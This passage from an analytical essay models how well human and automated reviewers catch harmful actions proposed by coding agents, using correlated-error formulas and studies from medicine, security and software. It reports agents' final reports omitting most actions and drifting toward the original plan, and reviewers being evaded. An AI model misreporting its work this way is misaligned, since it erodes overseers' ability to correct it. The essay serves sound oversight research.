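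The planted proposals are the most useful part because the three explanations predict different responses to them. A reviewer acting out of habit approves the planted action about as quickly as a routine one. A reviewer who trusts the agent for good reason approves routine requests quickly but slows down and rejects the planted one. Decision times should be compared within the same person, since a developer who has seen `npm test` hundreds of times can recognize it in a second without being careless.

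Another check is to change the appearance of some prompts at random. If reviewers then catch more planted actions without rejecting more harmless ones, habit was part of the problem. If they reject more of both, the new design may only have made them more suspicious.

To test the monitoring explanation, the team must let a planted action start in a copy of the project, where it can do no damage. The team can then record whether the user stops the action and how much it would have destroyed by then. It can compare the catch rate for monitoring with the catch rate at the approval prompt. It should measure both rates separately for actions that are quick and hard to undo, because users have little time to interrupt those.

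The 13.6% catch rate in Anthropic's seeded test is hard to reconcile with reviewers carefully choosing which actions to check, at least when they are paid to work on somebody else's code. We can't tell from the 97% approval rate whether developers protecting their own projects do better.

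## When the reviewer misses the same errors as the agent

The value of human approval depends on how often the human reviewer catches the agent's mistakes that get past any deny rules or automated reviewer. If the human reviewer tends to overlook the same mistakes as the agent, they can catch a far smaller share of these than of harmful actions in general.

### How a better agent lowers the catch rate

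Suppose half of an agent's harmful actions are obvious, such as deleting a folder called `backups`. The other half are plausible, such as clearing a live database that has almost the same name as a test copy. The reviewer catches 90% of the obvious ones and 10% of the plausible ones, or 50% overall. The developer then installs a new version of the agent that avoids 90% of the obvious mistakes but makes just as many plausible ones. The table uses the costs from the running example and a false-rejection rate of 5%.

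| Per 10,000 requests | Old agent | New agent |
|---|---|---|
| Obvious harmful actions | 50 | 5 |
| Plausible harmful actions | 50 | 50 |
| Harmful actions the reviewer rejects | 50 | 9.5 |
| Harmful actions that run | 50 | 45.5 |
| **Catch rate, h** | **50%** | **17%** |
| **Value of one review, V** | **$22.01** | **$1.76** |

The reviewer is as good as before but now catches only about 17% of harmful actions. The new agent proposes 45% fewer harmful actions, yet the number that run falls by only 9%, because the reviewer was already catching most of the mistakes the new version avoids. A team that updated the base rate of harmful actions but kept its old measured catch rate of 50% would value each review at $10.76, about six times its actual value.

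An automated filter that stops 90% of the obvious actions has the same effect on the catch rate. A team should therefore choose new seeds and measure again whenever the agent or the filters change, because it would still measure 50% with seeds based on the old agent's mistakes.

### The chance that two checks miss the same action

Two checks have correlated misses when they fail on the same actions more often than their separate miss rates would predict. The chance that both miss a harmful action is

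m₁m₂ + ρ√(m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂))

Here m₁ is the share of harmful actions that the first check misses, and m₂ is the share that the second misses. Each check gets a 1 for every harmful action it misses and a 0 for every one it catches, and ρ (rho) is the correlation between the two sets of scores. ρ is 0 if the checks fail independently, positive if they tend to miss the same actions, and negative if each tends to catch what the other misses.

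The first term, m₁m₂, is the joint miss rate of two independent checks. If each check misses 40% of harmful actions, 16% get past both when ρ is 0 and about 23% when ρ is 0.3. When ρ is 1, 40% get past both, so the second check adds nothing.

We can treat the agent as the first check. Of all the harmful actions it might propose in its work, it avoids some and fails to avoid a share m₁. Every harmful action at the approval step is one of those failures, so we need the reviewer's miss rate on them alone. Dividing the joint miss rate by m₁ gives

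reviewer's miss rate on the agent's errors = m₂ + ρ√(m₂(1 − m₂)(1 − m₁)/m₁)

Suppose the agent avoids 99% of the harmful actions it might take, and the reviewer would catch 60% of them if shown them all. With a ρ of just 0.05, the reviewer catches only 36% of the ones the agent proposes, and the value of a review falls from $27.01 to $14.82. At these miss rates, ρ can't exceed about 0.12, and at that value the reviewer catches none of the agent's errors. The same ρ lowers the reviewer's catch rate more when the agent is more reliable, because (1 − m₁)/m₁ increases as m₁ falls.

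### Some cases are hard for everyone

Software engineers once hoped to make critical systems safer by having several teams write the same program and using the majority answer. The method works best if the programs fail on different inputs. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether they do.

Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program for a simple anti-missile system from the same specification, and were told not to discuss it. Every program had to pass 200 tests, and the researchers then ran all 27 on one million random inputs. Twenty-three programs gave correct results more than 99.9% of the time. But eight programs failed together on two of the inputs, and two or more failed together on 1,255. If the programs had failed independently, that last number would have been about 127,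 according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026).

About half of the faults that Knight and Leveson found involved two or more programs, and all the shared faults they had analyzed appeared at both universities. One was in a test for whether three points lie on a straight line, which a programmer can do by checking the angle at one of the points. If the points are in line, the angle is 180 degrees at the middle point and zero at either end. More than one student forgot to check for zero. The researchers blamed a poor understanding of geometry, since the specification was clear.

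Eckhardt and Lee (1985) had already developed a theory of such coincident errors. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* explains its central idea, that the chance of failure, θ(x), varies with the case x. Two programmers who never communicate will both fail on case x with probability θ(x)². When some cases are harder than others, the average of θ(x)² is larger than the square of the average θ(x), so the programmers' failures are still correlated.

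If harmful actions are split evenly between obvious and plausible ones, two reviewers who each miss 10% of the obvious ones and 90% of the plausible ones have an overall miss rate of 50%. When they decide separately, 41% of harmful actions get past both of them, compared with the 25% we would expect if their errors were independent, which gives a ρ of 0.64.

Coding agents produce the same pattern. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with 48 programs written by agents in three programming languages. At least two programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. The faults were concentrated in two of the specification's 15 conditions. Many programs used the circle that passes through three points when they needed the smallest circle that contains them, and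 agents from different companies made this mistake in all three languages.

These experiments show that using different people, companies or models isn't enough to make errors independent. They don't give a value of ρ for an approval step, because nobody in them reviewed anyone else's work. People and models can also find the same cases hard. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) cites evidence from breast-cancer screening that growths radiologists find difficult to diagnose are difficult for AI systems too.

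### The reviewer lacks the same facts

When a command deletes a job by its number, the agent may know no more about the job's owner than the reviewer does, so both can make the same mistake for the same reason.

Checks of scientific papers show how hard missing information is to notice. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through several AI models and two commercial review tools. The best system found 71 errors, and all of them together found 93. Litvak had created the remaining seven by deleting information from the papers. Adding another system of the same kind might not have helped, because the papers no longer contained the evidence.

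*The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) similarly argues that an AI reviewing code without an outside specification can only compare the code with itself, so it can't tell whether the code does what the user wanted.

People may be no worse at catching omissions than other errors. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a study in which physicians checked AI-drafted messages to patients. They caught only a quarter to a third of the omissions, and about the same share of other errors. But physicians know what a message to a patient should contain, which may help them notice what is missing. A developer approving a command in an unfamiliar project has less to compare it with.

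Giving the reviewer the facts it lacks can reduce these misses. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested Anthropic's automated reviewer on two sets of invented attacks, one of which Anthropic never saw. Anthropic then strengthened the reviewer, mainly by giving it more information about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository was public. Its miss rate across both sets fell from 12% to 7%. On the unseen set, it caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught.

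### The reviewer relies on the agent's account

Reviewers often learn what an agent has done from the agent's own description, which can omit or repeat its mistakes. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared agents' final reports with the software's logs in thousands of real coding sessions. On average, a report referred to about one action in eleven. A model that read only the report could reconstruct roughly a fifth of the log, judged by the types of action.

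It is reasonable for summaries to be short, since few people want to read about every file an agent opened. But the reports covered about the same share of the work whether or not the user later had to correct the agent, so a reviewer couldn't treat missing detail as a warning. The reports also resembled the agent's original plan more closely as the work moved further from that plan. This could make the departure harder to notice, because the user may already have agreed to the plan.

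*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes a reviewer who missed the same error as an agent ordering food. The agent's log listed three items as added to the cart, and the participant believed it, although the browser showed only two. In a later part of the research, participants judged whether an agent's finished answer was correct, and those who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent had followed a reasonable process. Each part had only 12 participants, so these are useful examples but poor evidence of how often reviewers miss an agent's errors.

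### The proposal influences the reviewer

A person who sees an answer before forming their own may anchor on it, judging the case from that starting point. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

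The suggestions were right for the first ten mammograms, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust them. An agent that proposes hundreds of harmless commands gives its reviewer much more reason to trust it. The radiologists had all the evidence they needed, so the suggestions caused their extra errors.

Training doesn't reliably prevent reviewers from missing an AI's errors. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* summarizes a trial in which 44 physicians, all with 20 hours of AI training, diagnosed six fictional cases. They could consult ChatGPT, and about 70% did. The researchers inserted serious errors into the advice one group received. That group lost 14 to 18 percentage points of accuracy, according to Amoei and colleagues.

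Models can also anchor on people's judgments. Amoei and colleagues describe a trial in which a model gave every diagnosis on the clinician's list in 48% of the sampled cases when it answered after the clinician, but in 3% when it answered first. An automated reviewer that sees a person's approval before it decides may therefore do little more than repeat it.

### Training rewards what evaluators accept

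Developers train models partly by rewarding the outputs that evaluators prefer. Evaluators can penalize only the mistakes they notice, so this training may remove obvious mistakes and leave plausible ones. Researchers have found that models trained this way can become better at convincing evaluators without becoming more accurate. If the reviewer who approves the agent's actions overlooks the same things as those evaluators, the agent's remaining errors will be the ones the reviewer is least likely to catch.

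The problem may be worse when the reviewer is also a model. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports that models make more similar errors as they become more capable, even after accounting for the agreement that higher accuracy would produce. The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions. The tests used exam-style questions, so the trend may be weaker for decisions about commands, where a reviewer can have different information from the agent.

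### The overlap in the 1,053-tester experiment

The experiment in which testers caught 13.6% of dangerous commands also shows how often they and an automated reviewer missed the same ones. Anthropic reports that the automated reviewer blocked 800 commands that testers approved, and that testers rejected six that it allowed. We can use subtraction to find how many commands both caught and how many both missed.

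| | Automated reviewer blocked | Automated reviewer allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| **Total** | **937** | **116** | **1,053** |

The percentages below are calculated from these counts, and Anthropic did not publish them. Testers caught only six (5.2%) of the 116 commands that the automated reviewer missed. If the testers' misses had been independent of the reviewer's, they would have caught about 16. Adding the testers raises the share of commands caught from 89.0% to 89.6%. With independent misses, the share would have risen to about 90.5%.

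The correlation ρ of about 0.09 is more serious than it looks, because with these two miss rates it could not have been higher than 0.14, the value at which testers would have caught none of the automated reviewer's misses. When one check misses far more than the other, the conditional catch rate, here 5.2%, is a much better guide than ρ.

In the running example at a base rate of 1%, a person who reviewed every request the automated reviewer allowed would prevent about 29 cents of expected loss per $2 review. Using the overall catch rate of 13.6% would raise the estimate to 75 cents. Either way, the review costs more than it saves, but for more damaging actions the difference could change the decision about whether to review.

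This calculation is based on six commands. The 95% interval for the 5.2% figure is about 2% to 11%, so chance probably doesn't explain the whole gap between 5.2% and 13.6%, but the true figure could easily be twice as high. Some of the 110 shared misses may also be labeling errors, where both the testers and the automated reviewer were right to allow the command.

The table also measures overlap with an automated reviewer, not with the agent, which had proposed none of these commands. A reviewer's misses could overlap more with the agent's, because the agent writes the description the reviewer reads.

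### People who caught the machine's mistakes

Reviewers don't always accept a machine's errors. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) studied a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call workers decide whether to investigate reports of abuse or neglect. From August 2016, a computer model showed the workers a risk score from 1 to 20 for most cases. A technical fault sometimes gave the model wrong information, such as zeros for a family that had a history with the service, so the workers saw a wrong score.

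The researchers later calculated what the score should have been. Among cases where workers saw a score between 11 and 15, they sent almost 60% for investigation when the score was too low and about 30% otherwise. They had no warning that any score was wrong, so they must have recognized the higher risk from other information.

The workers also overrode some scores that were too high. A high enough score triggered a default decision to investigate, which workers could overturn only with a supervisor's approval. They declined to investigate 34% of all cases that triggered this default and 43% of those that triggered it by mistake. That difference is modest, and the workers showed no such clear pattern when scores were too high but below the highest range.

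Workers' decisions matched the corrected scores better than they matched the scores on their screens. A corrected score is still only a prediction, but the outcomes also support the workers' decisions. Among the investigated cases with displayed scores of 11 to 15, social workers offered services in more than half of those where the score was too low, compared with 15% of the rest.

De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest several reasons for this. The workers heard the call themselves and could look up the family's records, which still contained the correct information. They also had experience making these decisions without a score. The study used existing data, so the researchers couldn't test which of these reasons mattered most. But the fault affected only the model's input. If the records had been wrong too, the workers could have made the same mistake as the model.

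Other comparisons also find that people and models often fail on different cases. *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026) tested people and four AI models on 999 images that might have been fake legal evidence. People's correct answers correlated with each model's at 0.26 to 0.34, while the models' correct answers correlated with each other's at 0.66 to 0.84. In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026), human reviewers of research papers raised about nine concerns per paper that no AI reviewer mentioned, on matters such as scope and novelty.

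These are good reasons to expect a person to add something that a second model wouldn't. However, the people in both comparisons judged the material directly. A developer who reads an agent's explanation before deciding may judge less independently.

### When a person's errors are independent

The call workers' advantage came from information that the fault hadn't affected. A developer reviewing an action gets a similar advantage by using a source other than the agent's message to check the fact that would make the action harmful. For example, before approving the deletion of a job, the developer could look up the job's owner on the cluster.

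A developer who already knows the answer can check the agent's action quickly. Someone who runs a database knows which copy holds live data, even if the copies have similar names, but a contractor who learned about both copies from the agent does not. The same person can therefore be a fairly independent reviewer on one project and a poor one on another.

Amoei and colleagues recommend that clinicians record their own judgment before they see the model's. A developer who did this for every command would be doing much of the agent's work, but they could still write down which database an important migration should change before the agent proposes the migration. If the agent then names a different database, the mismatch is easy to see.

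Amoei and colleagues propose testing whether two checks are independent by giving both the same cases separately and counting how often both are wrong. In their invented example of 1,000 cases, clinicians are wrong in 9.5%, a model is wrong in 7.5%, and both are wrong in 1.5%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in only 0.71%. The correlation between their errors (ρ) is about 0.10, and the clinicians are wrong in 20% of the cases the model gets wrong, about twice their overall error rate.

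Showing that errors are close to independent takes far more cases. Amoei and colleagues give the example of a hospital that accepts a model only if the audit can rule out a joint error rate more than 1.2 times the rate expected if errors were independent. With the error rates in their example, a pair whose errors were independent would pass only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases and 60% with 20,000.

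A team valuing an approval step can avoid most of this work because it doesn't need to know ρ. If it takes its seeds from mistakes the agent has made and shows them with the agent's own descriptions, the share that reviewers reject can be used directly as the catch rate in the formula.

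## Adding a second or third approver

If one reviewer misses too many harmful actions, a team can require a second person to review the same request, with the action normally running only if both approve it. Two reviewers should catch more harmful actions than one, but they take twice as much time, and either can block harmless work. Whether the second reviewer is worth adding depends on how many of the first reviewer's misses they would catch.

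### What each extra approver adds

Suppose k approvers see every request and any one of them can reject it. If each has a catch rate of h and they decide independently, a harmful action runs only when all of them approve it, which has a probability of (1 − h)ᵏ. All of them approve a harmless action with a probability of (1 − f)ᵏ. The group's catch rate, false-rejection rate and value are therefore

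hₖ = 1 − (1 − h)ᵏ

fₖ = 1 − (1 − f)ᵏ

Vₖ = phₖL − (1 − p)fₖB − kc

The first formula underestimates how many harmful actions get through when some are hard for every approver to catch. In the previous section's example, half the harmful actions are obvious and half look plausible. Each approver catches 90% of the obvious ones and 10% of the plausible ones, so 41% of all harmful actions get past two approvers. The table uses the running example's costs, a base rate of 1% and a false-rejection rate of 5% for each approver.

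| | One approver | Two approvers | Three approvers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catch rate if misses were independent | 50% | 75% | 87.5% |
| Catch rate with obvious and plausible actions | 50% | 59% | 63.5% |
| False-rejection rate | 5% | 9.75% | 14.3% |
| Value if misses were independent | $22.01 | $31.57 | $34.93 |
| **Value with obvious and plausible actions** | **$22.01** | **$23.57** | **$22.93** |

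The second approver adds $1.56 per request, and the third loses $0.64. A team that assumed the approvers' mistakes were independent would have expected gains of $9.56 and $3.36, and would have hired both.

Over 10,000 requests, the second approver stops nine more harmful actions, blocks about 470 more harmless ones and takes 333 hours to do it. Showing the second approver only the requests that the first has approved helps a little, saving about 11 cents per request, because blocked actions need no further review. A third approver who saw only what the first two had approved would still lose 44 cents.

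The table may overstate the cost of false rejections, because approvers probably also agree about which harmless actions look alarming. If every approver objected to the same 5% of harmless actions, the second would add $2.50 of value and the third 25 cents. The truth is probably between this case and the table's, and in both a third approver like the first two is close to worthless.

Some of a second approver's apparent benefit comes only from rejecting more actions, which the team could do more cheaply by asking its one reviewer to be more suspicious. If that reviewer rejected 9.75% of harmless actions, as the pair does, they would catch about 56% of harmful ones, assuming their impressions of each type of action follow a bell curve. The pair catches 59%, but using one reviewer saves a $2 review, so the single reviewer is worth $24.17 and the pair $23.57.

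### How many independent people a group is worth

In *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, Clemen and Winkler (1985) studied a related problem in which several sources estimate the same quantity with correlated errors. Together, the sources are worth as much as a smaller number of independent ones.

The size of that smaller number is easy to derive when all the sources are equally accurate and every pair has the same correlation, ρ. If one estimate has an error variance of s², the average of k estimates has a variance of s²[1 + (k − 1)ρ]/k. The average of n independent estimates has a variance of s²/n. Setting the two equal gives

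n = k/[1 + (k − 1)ρ]

If the correlation between reviewers' errors (ρ) is 0.5, two reviewers are worth 1.33 independent ones and three are worth 1.5. As reviewers are added, the equivalent number of independent reviewers approaches 1/ρ, so at this correlation any number of reviewers is worth no more than two independent ones. Clemen and Winkler warn in their abstract that the value of each further source can decrease very rapidly.

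This formula applies to approvals only if the approvers rate how dangerous each action looks and the team averages the ratings before deciding. Averaging n independent ratings multiplies d′ by the square root of n. In Hossain and colleagues' study, people who saw the conventional approval prompt had a d′ of 1.26. Two reviewers of that quality would reach about 1.78 if they were independent but only 1.45 with a ρ of 0.5, and at that ρ no number of reviewers could exceed 1.78. In the same study, one person who saw the exact tool arguments had a d′ of 1.45, and one with the Consent Ledger had 1.77. Those measurements are rough, but they suggest that a better prompt can raise one reviewer's d′ as much as adding reviewers would.

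The formula assumes normally distributed errors with no shared bias. If everyone underestimates the danger of the same commands, averaging their ratings doesn't remove the bias. Here ρ is the correlation between errors in ratings, not between yes-or-no misses as in the previous section.

The cap of 1/ρ doesn't apply when approvers vote and one rejection is enough to block an action. Each new approver has another 10% chance of catching a plausible harmful action, so the group's catch rate rises slowly toward 100%. But the group would need seven approvers to catch 76% of these actions, about the same share as two independent approvers would catch, and a group of seven would also reject 30% of harmless requests.

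### One rejection, a majority or all

So far, a single rejection has blocked the action, so approval had to be unanimous. A team could instead follow the majority, or block an action only when everyone rejects it. The table compares these rules for three approvers, using the same mix of harmful actions, with a single approver for reference.

| Rule | Obvious actions caught | Plausible actions caught | Catch rate | False-rejection rate | V if B = $20 | V if B = $100 |
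|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One approver only | 90% | 10% | 50% | 5% | $22.01 | $18.05 |
| One rejection of three blocks | 99.9% | 27.1% | 63.5% | 14.3% | $22.93 | $11.63 |
| Two of three (majority) | 97.2% | 2.8% | 50% | 0.7% | $18.86 | $18.28 |
| All three must reject | 72.9% | 0.1% | 36.5% | 0.01% | $12.25 | $12.24 |

Deciding by majority vote makes approvers better at catching obviously harmful actions, which most of them notice, and worse at catching plausible-looking ones, which most of them miss. Three independent reviewers with the 13.6% catch rate from Anthropic's experiment would catch only about 5% of harmful actions by majority vote. If one rejection were enough to block an action, they would catch about 35%.

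The main advantage of a majority vote is that it blocks very little harmless work, so it does better when a wrong rejection is expensive. A team can get the same decisions more cheaply by asking a third person only when the first two disagree. In some breast-screening programs, two radiologists read each mammogram and a third settles disagreements. In the running example, the first two approvers would disagree on about 10% of requests, so review would cost about $4.19 per request instead of $6. At the usual $20 per wrong rejection, this arrangement is worth $20.67, which is less than a single approver is worth. Once a wrong rejection costs more than about $53, the arrangement beats one approver, two approvers with a veto each, and every rule in the table.

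### Approvers who rely on each other

These calculations assume that a person reviews as carefully with a colleague as without one. Psychologists have found that people often make less effort when they share a task, an effect called social loafing. Skitka's *Automation*, a report for NASA, describes an experiment by Harkins and Szymanski in which people in groups of three thought of 75% as many uses for an object as people working alone. The groups also made more than twice as many errors when watching a screen for brief flashes.

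Even a small drop in effort would cancel the benefit of a second approver. Suppose the approvers take as long as before and make the same false rejections, but each catches 78% of obvious actions instead of 90%, and 8.7% of plausible ones instead of 10%. With both rates down about 13%, the pair is worth no more than one person working alone.

Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, warned that extra guards could make nuclear facilities less safe for this kind of reason. He identified three ways for redundancy to backfire:

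- **Common-mode error.** An added component can make the others fail too, as when a new guard secretly works for the attackers.
- **Social shirking.** Each guard does less because others are on duty.
- **Overcompensation.** People take more risks because they feel better protected.

A dishonest approver is a limited threat when one rejection blocks an action, because they can't get anything approved alone. They are a much greater threat if any one person's approval is enough. A team that adds a second approver could also easily overcompensate by taking more risks, since it may feel safe letting the agent work on live systems. In the example, if this led to 22% more harmful proposals, as many would run with two approvers as had run with one.

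The benefit of adding approvers depends heavily on how much shirking it causes. In *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, Bunn (2004) recalculated Sagan's illustration, in which a lone guard is 75% effective and each added guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. By the same arithmetic as for approvers, two guards are 84% effective together, three are slightly worse and six are useless. Bunn then assumed that each new guard reduces the others' effectiveness by 15% of its current level instead. Combined effectiveness then rises to about 92% with five guards and declines slowly after that. With a 5% reduction, it rises to nearly 100% and stays there for any plausible number of guards.

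Bunn pointed out that no public data showed which curve was right, and recommended using mock attacks to find out. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, later simulated a security system and found support for two of Sagan's three mechanisms, but a simulation can't supply the missing data. A team with approvers can measure the effect of adding a second one by giving the same seeds to people working alone and in pairs.

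### Two people watching one automated aid

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested whether a second person protects against trusting a machine too much. They had 144 students operate a simple flight simulator, 48 alone and 96 in pairs. An automated aid alerted them to events that needed a response, but it missed six events and gave six wrong instructions. The students knew that the aid could be wrong and that their gauges and map were always right.

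On average, they missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions. Pairs did no better than individuals on either measure. A rough calculation suggests that pairs would have made about 1.4 fewer errors of each kind if their members had erred independently. A study this size would probably have detected a difference that large, though it could have missed a small benefit.

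Relying on the aid seems to have been the problem. In an earlier experiment with the same software, students missed an average of 2.44 of six such events with the aid and 0.18 without it. Both people in each pair had the aid, so both had the same reason to stop checking the gauges.

The pilot pressed all the buttons, however, while the co-pilot helped to monitor the screen and worked through multiplication problems. That makes the co-pilot closer to a colleague who glances at approval requests while doing their own job than to a second approver. Displaying the word "Verify" with each instruction made no difference. Students who had learned about both kinds of error beforehand followed 2.59 wrong instructions on average, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training, but they missed as many unannounced events as everyone else.

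### Seeing the first decision

An approver who can see that a colleague has already approved a request may simply agree. Suppose the second approver does this half the time. They would catch half as many of the first approver's misses, and if agreeing took no time, their contribution would fall from $1.56 to about 78 cents per request. If they read every request for two minutes and still simply agreed half the time, the team would lose 22 cents per request.

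Differences in rank could make this worse. A junior developer who sees the team lead's approval may assume that the lead knows something they don't, which is often true. But the lead may have approved without reading the command, expecting the junior developer to check it. The software can prevent copying by hiding each decision until both are in, but either person may still check less carefully because they expect the other to look.

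Many hospitals require two nurses to check certain medicines before giving them to a patient. The second check can be independent or "primed", meaning the first nurse tells the second what to expect. PCHSS's *Let me double check. Or, maybe, let me not…* describes a study by Westbrook and colleagues, who watched 298 nurses give medicines to more than 1,500 patients in a children's hospital. The nurses carried out over 90% of the required double checks, but only about 1% of the checks were fully independent, according to *Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking*, a review of such studies. Primed checks brought no significant benefit over a single nurse checking alone.

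### Whether double-checking medicines prevents errors

*Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (Koyama, Maddox and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 13 hospital studies and found too little evidence to say whether double-checking works. Only three studies were of good quality. One of these found significantly fewer errors with double-checking, one found no link, and the third measured only how often staff followed the rule to double-check. In the studies that measured this, staff followed the rule for 52% to 97% of doses. None of the 13 examined whether double-checking reduced harm to patients, and only three reported whether the second check was independent.

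A second check may help more with some types of error than others. According to NursingCenter (2019), one study in the review found that double checks caught the wrong vial more often than single checks did. They also caught more of the complex errors in weight-based doses, but that difference wasn't significant. This would fit the idea that a second person mostly adds another chance to notice something visible, although one study is weak evidence for it.

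*Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* cites an older comparison in which nurses made 2.98 errors per 1,000 medicines with single checks and 2.12 with double checks. The second check prevented about 29% of errors, or one error for every 1,160 medicines. If each second check cost $2, preventing one error would cost about $2,300. That would be worth spending to prevent a potentially fatal overdose, but not to prevent a tablet from being given ten minutes late. The researchers who made the comparison doubted that the effect mattered clinically.

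*Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* also reports a favorable result, a 30% lower risk of omitted doses where staff double-checked prescriptions. But such comparisons can't easily separate the effect of the check from that of other differences between wards or patients. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), a patient-safety organization, still recommends independent checks for selected uses in its response to Koyama and colleagues, *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn't Dissuade Providers From Using Them Judiciously*. That position is reasonable because most of the studies tested a policy of double-checking without establishing that anyone had checked independently.

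Staff also often skip most of the check. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, staff in a simulated hospital room completed a median of one of the check's seven items. They may disagree about what the check covers, too. Under the policy at one of the 16 English hospital trusts in *Procedural and documentation variations in intravenous infusion administration*, the second signature confirmed the patient, the drug and the pump settings, but the nurses thought it confirmed only the contents of the bag or syringe. Two people approving an agent's database command could make the same mistake. One might check the syntax while each assumes the other has checked which database the command will change.

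### Where EU law requires two people

The EU's AI Act requires a second approver in one situation. Paragraph 5 of the European Commission's *Article 14* covers high-risk systems for remote biometric identification, such as software that matches a face on camera to a list of names. An organization using such a system may not act on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. Either person can therefore block the action.

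The requirement doesn't apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law. This exempts some of the uses where a false match could do the most damage.

The rule isn't in force yet. The amending regulation of July 2026, published on EUR-Lex, applies it to this group of systems from December 2, 2027. A system already in use by then is covered only if its design later changes significantly, but providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 even if the design doesn't change.

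The word "separately" should rule out the primed checks that hospitals ended up with, at least on paper, but the paragraph doesn't require the two people to use different information. If both compare the same blurred image with the same photograph, a close lookalike could fool them both. Having the second person check whether the suspect was in another city that day would be a much better safeguard.

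### When a second approver is worth the cost

A second approver's own catch rate says little about what they would add. What matters is x, the share of harmful actions that the first approves and the second would reject. Let y be the same share for harmless actions. If both see every request, the second is worth having when

pxL > (1 − p)yB + c

In the running example, x is 9% and the second approver breaks even at about 5.9%. With these two approvers, the second is worthwhile if the average loss from a harmful action is more than about $3,270. A third is worthwhile if the average loss is more than about $6,430.

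Now suppose the second approver is a database administrator who knows which database is live but pays little attention to anything else. They catch 90% of the plausible actions and 10% of the obvious ones. Alone, they catch 50% of harmful actions, the same as the first approver. Together, the two catch 91%, compared with the 75% they would catch if their misses were independent. The administrator adds $17.56 of value per request, eleven times as much as a second copy of the first approver, and would still be worth consulting if each review took them nearly 20 minutes.

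Few teams will find a second approver who perfectly complements the first, but they can look for someone who knows what the first doesn't. For a change to customer data, that might be the person responsible for the data, and for a payment, someone who can check the invoice with the supplier. An automated reviewer can also be the second check if it has access to facts the first approver lacks.

It makes sense to consult a specialist only about actions in their field. *Medical error in neonatal units*, a survey of 89 Italian units, linked this kind of selective checking to reports of frequent errors. Units that double-checked only high-risk drugs during preparation had six times the odds of reporting frequent errors as units that double-checked every drug. Selective checking is unlikely to have caused the whole difference, because units that did no double-checking did not have clearly higher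 odds than those that checked every drug. Units may simply differ in how carefully they record errors.

A second approver can also guard against a dishonest colleague or someone using a stolen account. Bunn notes that people who handle nuclear weapons routinely follow a two-person rule, and that Russia's nuclear weapons guards follow a three-person rule. For this purpose, it must be hard to bribe or impersonate both approvers, and it matters less whether they notice the same honest mistakes.

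To estimate x, a team can show the same seeds to both approvers separately and count the ones that only the second rejects. Sixty seeds that the first approver let through may be too few to tell whether x is above the break-even point of 5.9%. If the second approver rejected five of them, the estimate of x would be about 8%, with a 95% interval from 4% to 18%, which includes the break-even point. But a specialist like the database administrator would reject about 25 of the 60, and the team could then be confident that a second approval was worth adding.

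## Why rare errors are missed more often

When harmful actions become rarer, reviewers tend to miss a larger share of them. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect and have found it in people who search luggage, mammograms and email. Making an agent safer can therefore reduce the value of review both because there are fewer harmful actions to catch and because reviewers catch a smaller share of them.

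### Experiments with rare targets

In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked 12 people to look for tools in images that resembled X-rays of luggage, with see-through objects overlapping on a noisy background. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

Trained professionals show the effect too. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal work of 14 radiologists at a hospital's breast-screening service over nine months. Even with these added, only about 1% of the mammograms showed cancer, and the radiologists missed 15 of the 50 added cancers (30%). Nine months later, six of them read all 100 cases in one session, where half showed cancer, and missed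 12% of the cancers on average. All six found the same seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, so those seven were visible to radiologists who expected to find cancer.

The two settings differed in more than the base rate. In the later session, the radiologists knew that they were in a study and that no patient depended on their answers. Evans and colleagues argue that motivation should have been higher in the clinic, which would make the result more striking. But knowing that someone will score your answers can also make you careful, so the base rate may not explain the whole gap.

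*Hacking The Human* (Sawyer and Hancock, 2018) studied email handling, which is closer to approving an agent's actions. Participants each handled 300 emails in a simulated clerical job, and 1%, 5% or 20% of the emails were attacks, depending on their group. Attacks were significantly more likely to succeed in the 1% group. Each person in that group saw only three attacks, so the experiment is better evidence that the effect exists than of its exact size.

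The security company Kaspersky concludes that the more effective an email filter is, the more likely users are to be fooled by the messages that get through. A filter or a better agent can cause this by removing the obvious cases, as an earlier section explained, and by making people less ready to notice the rest.

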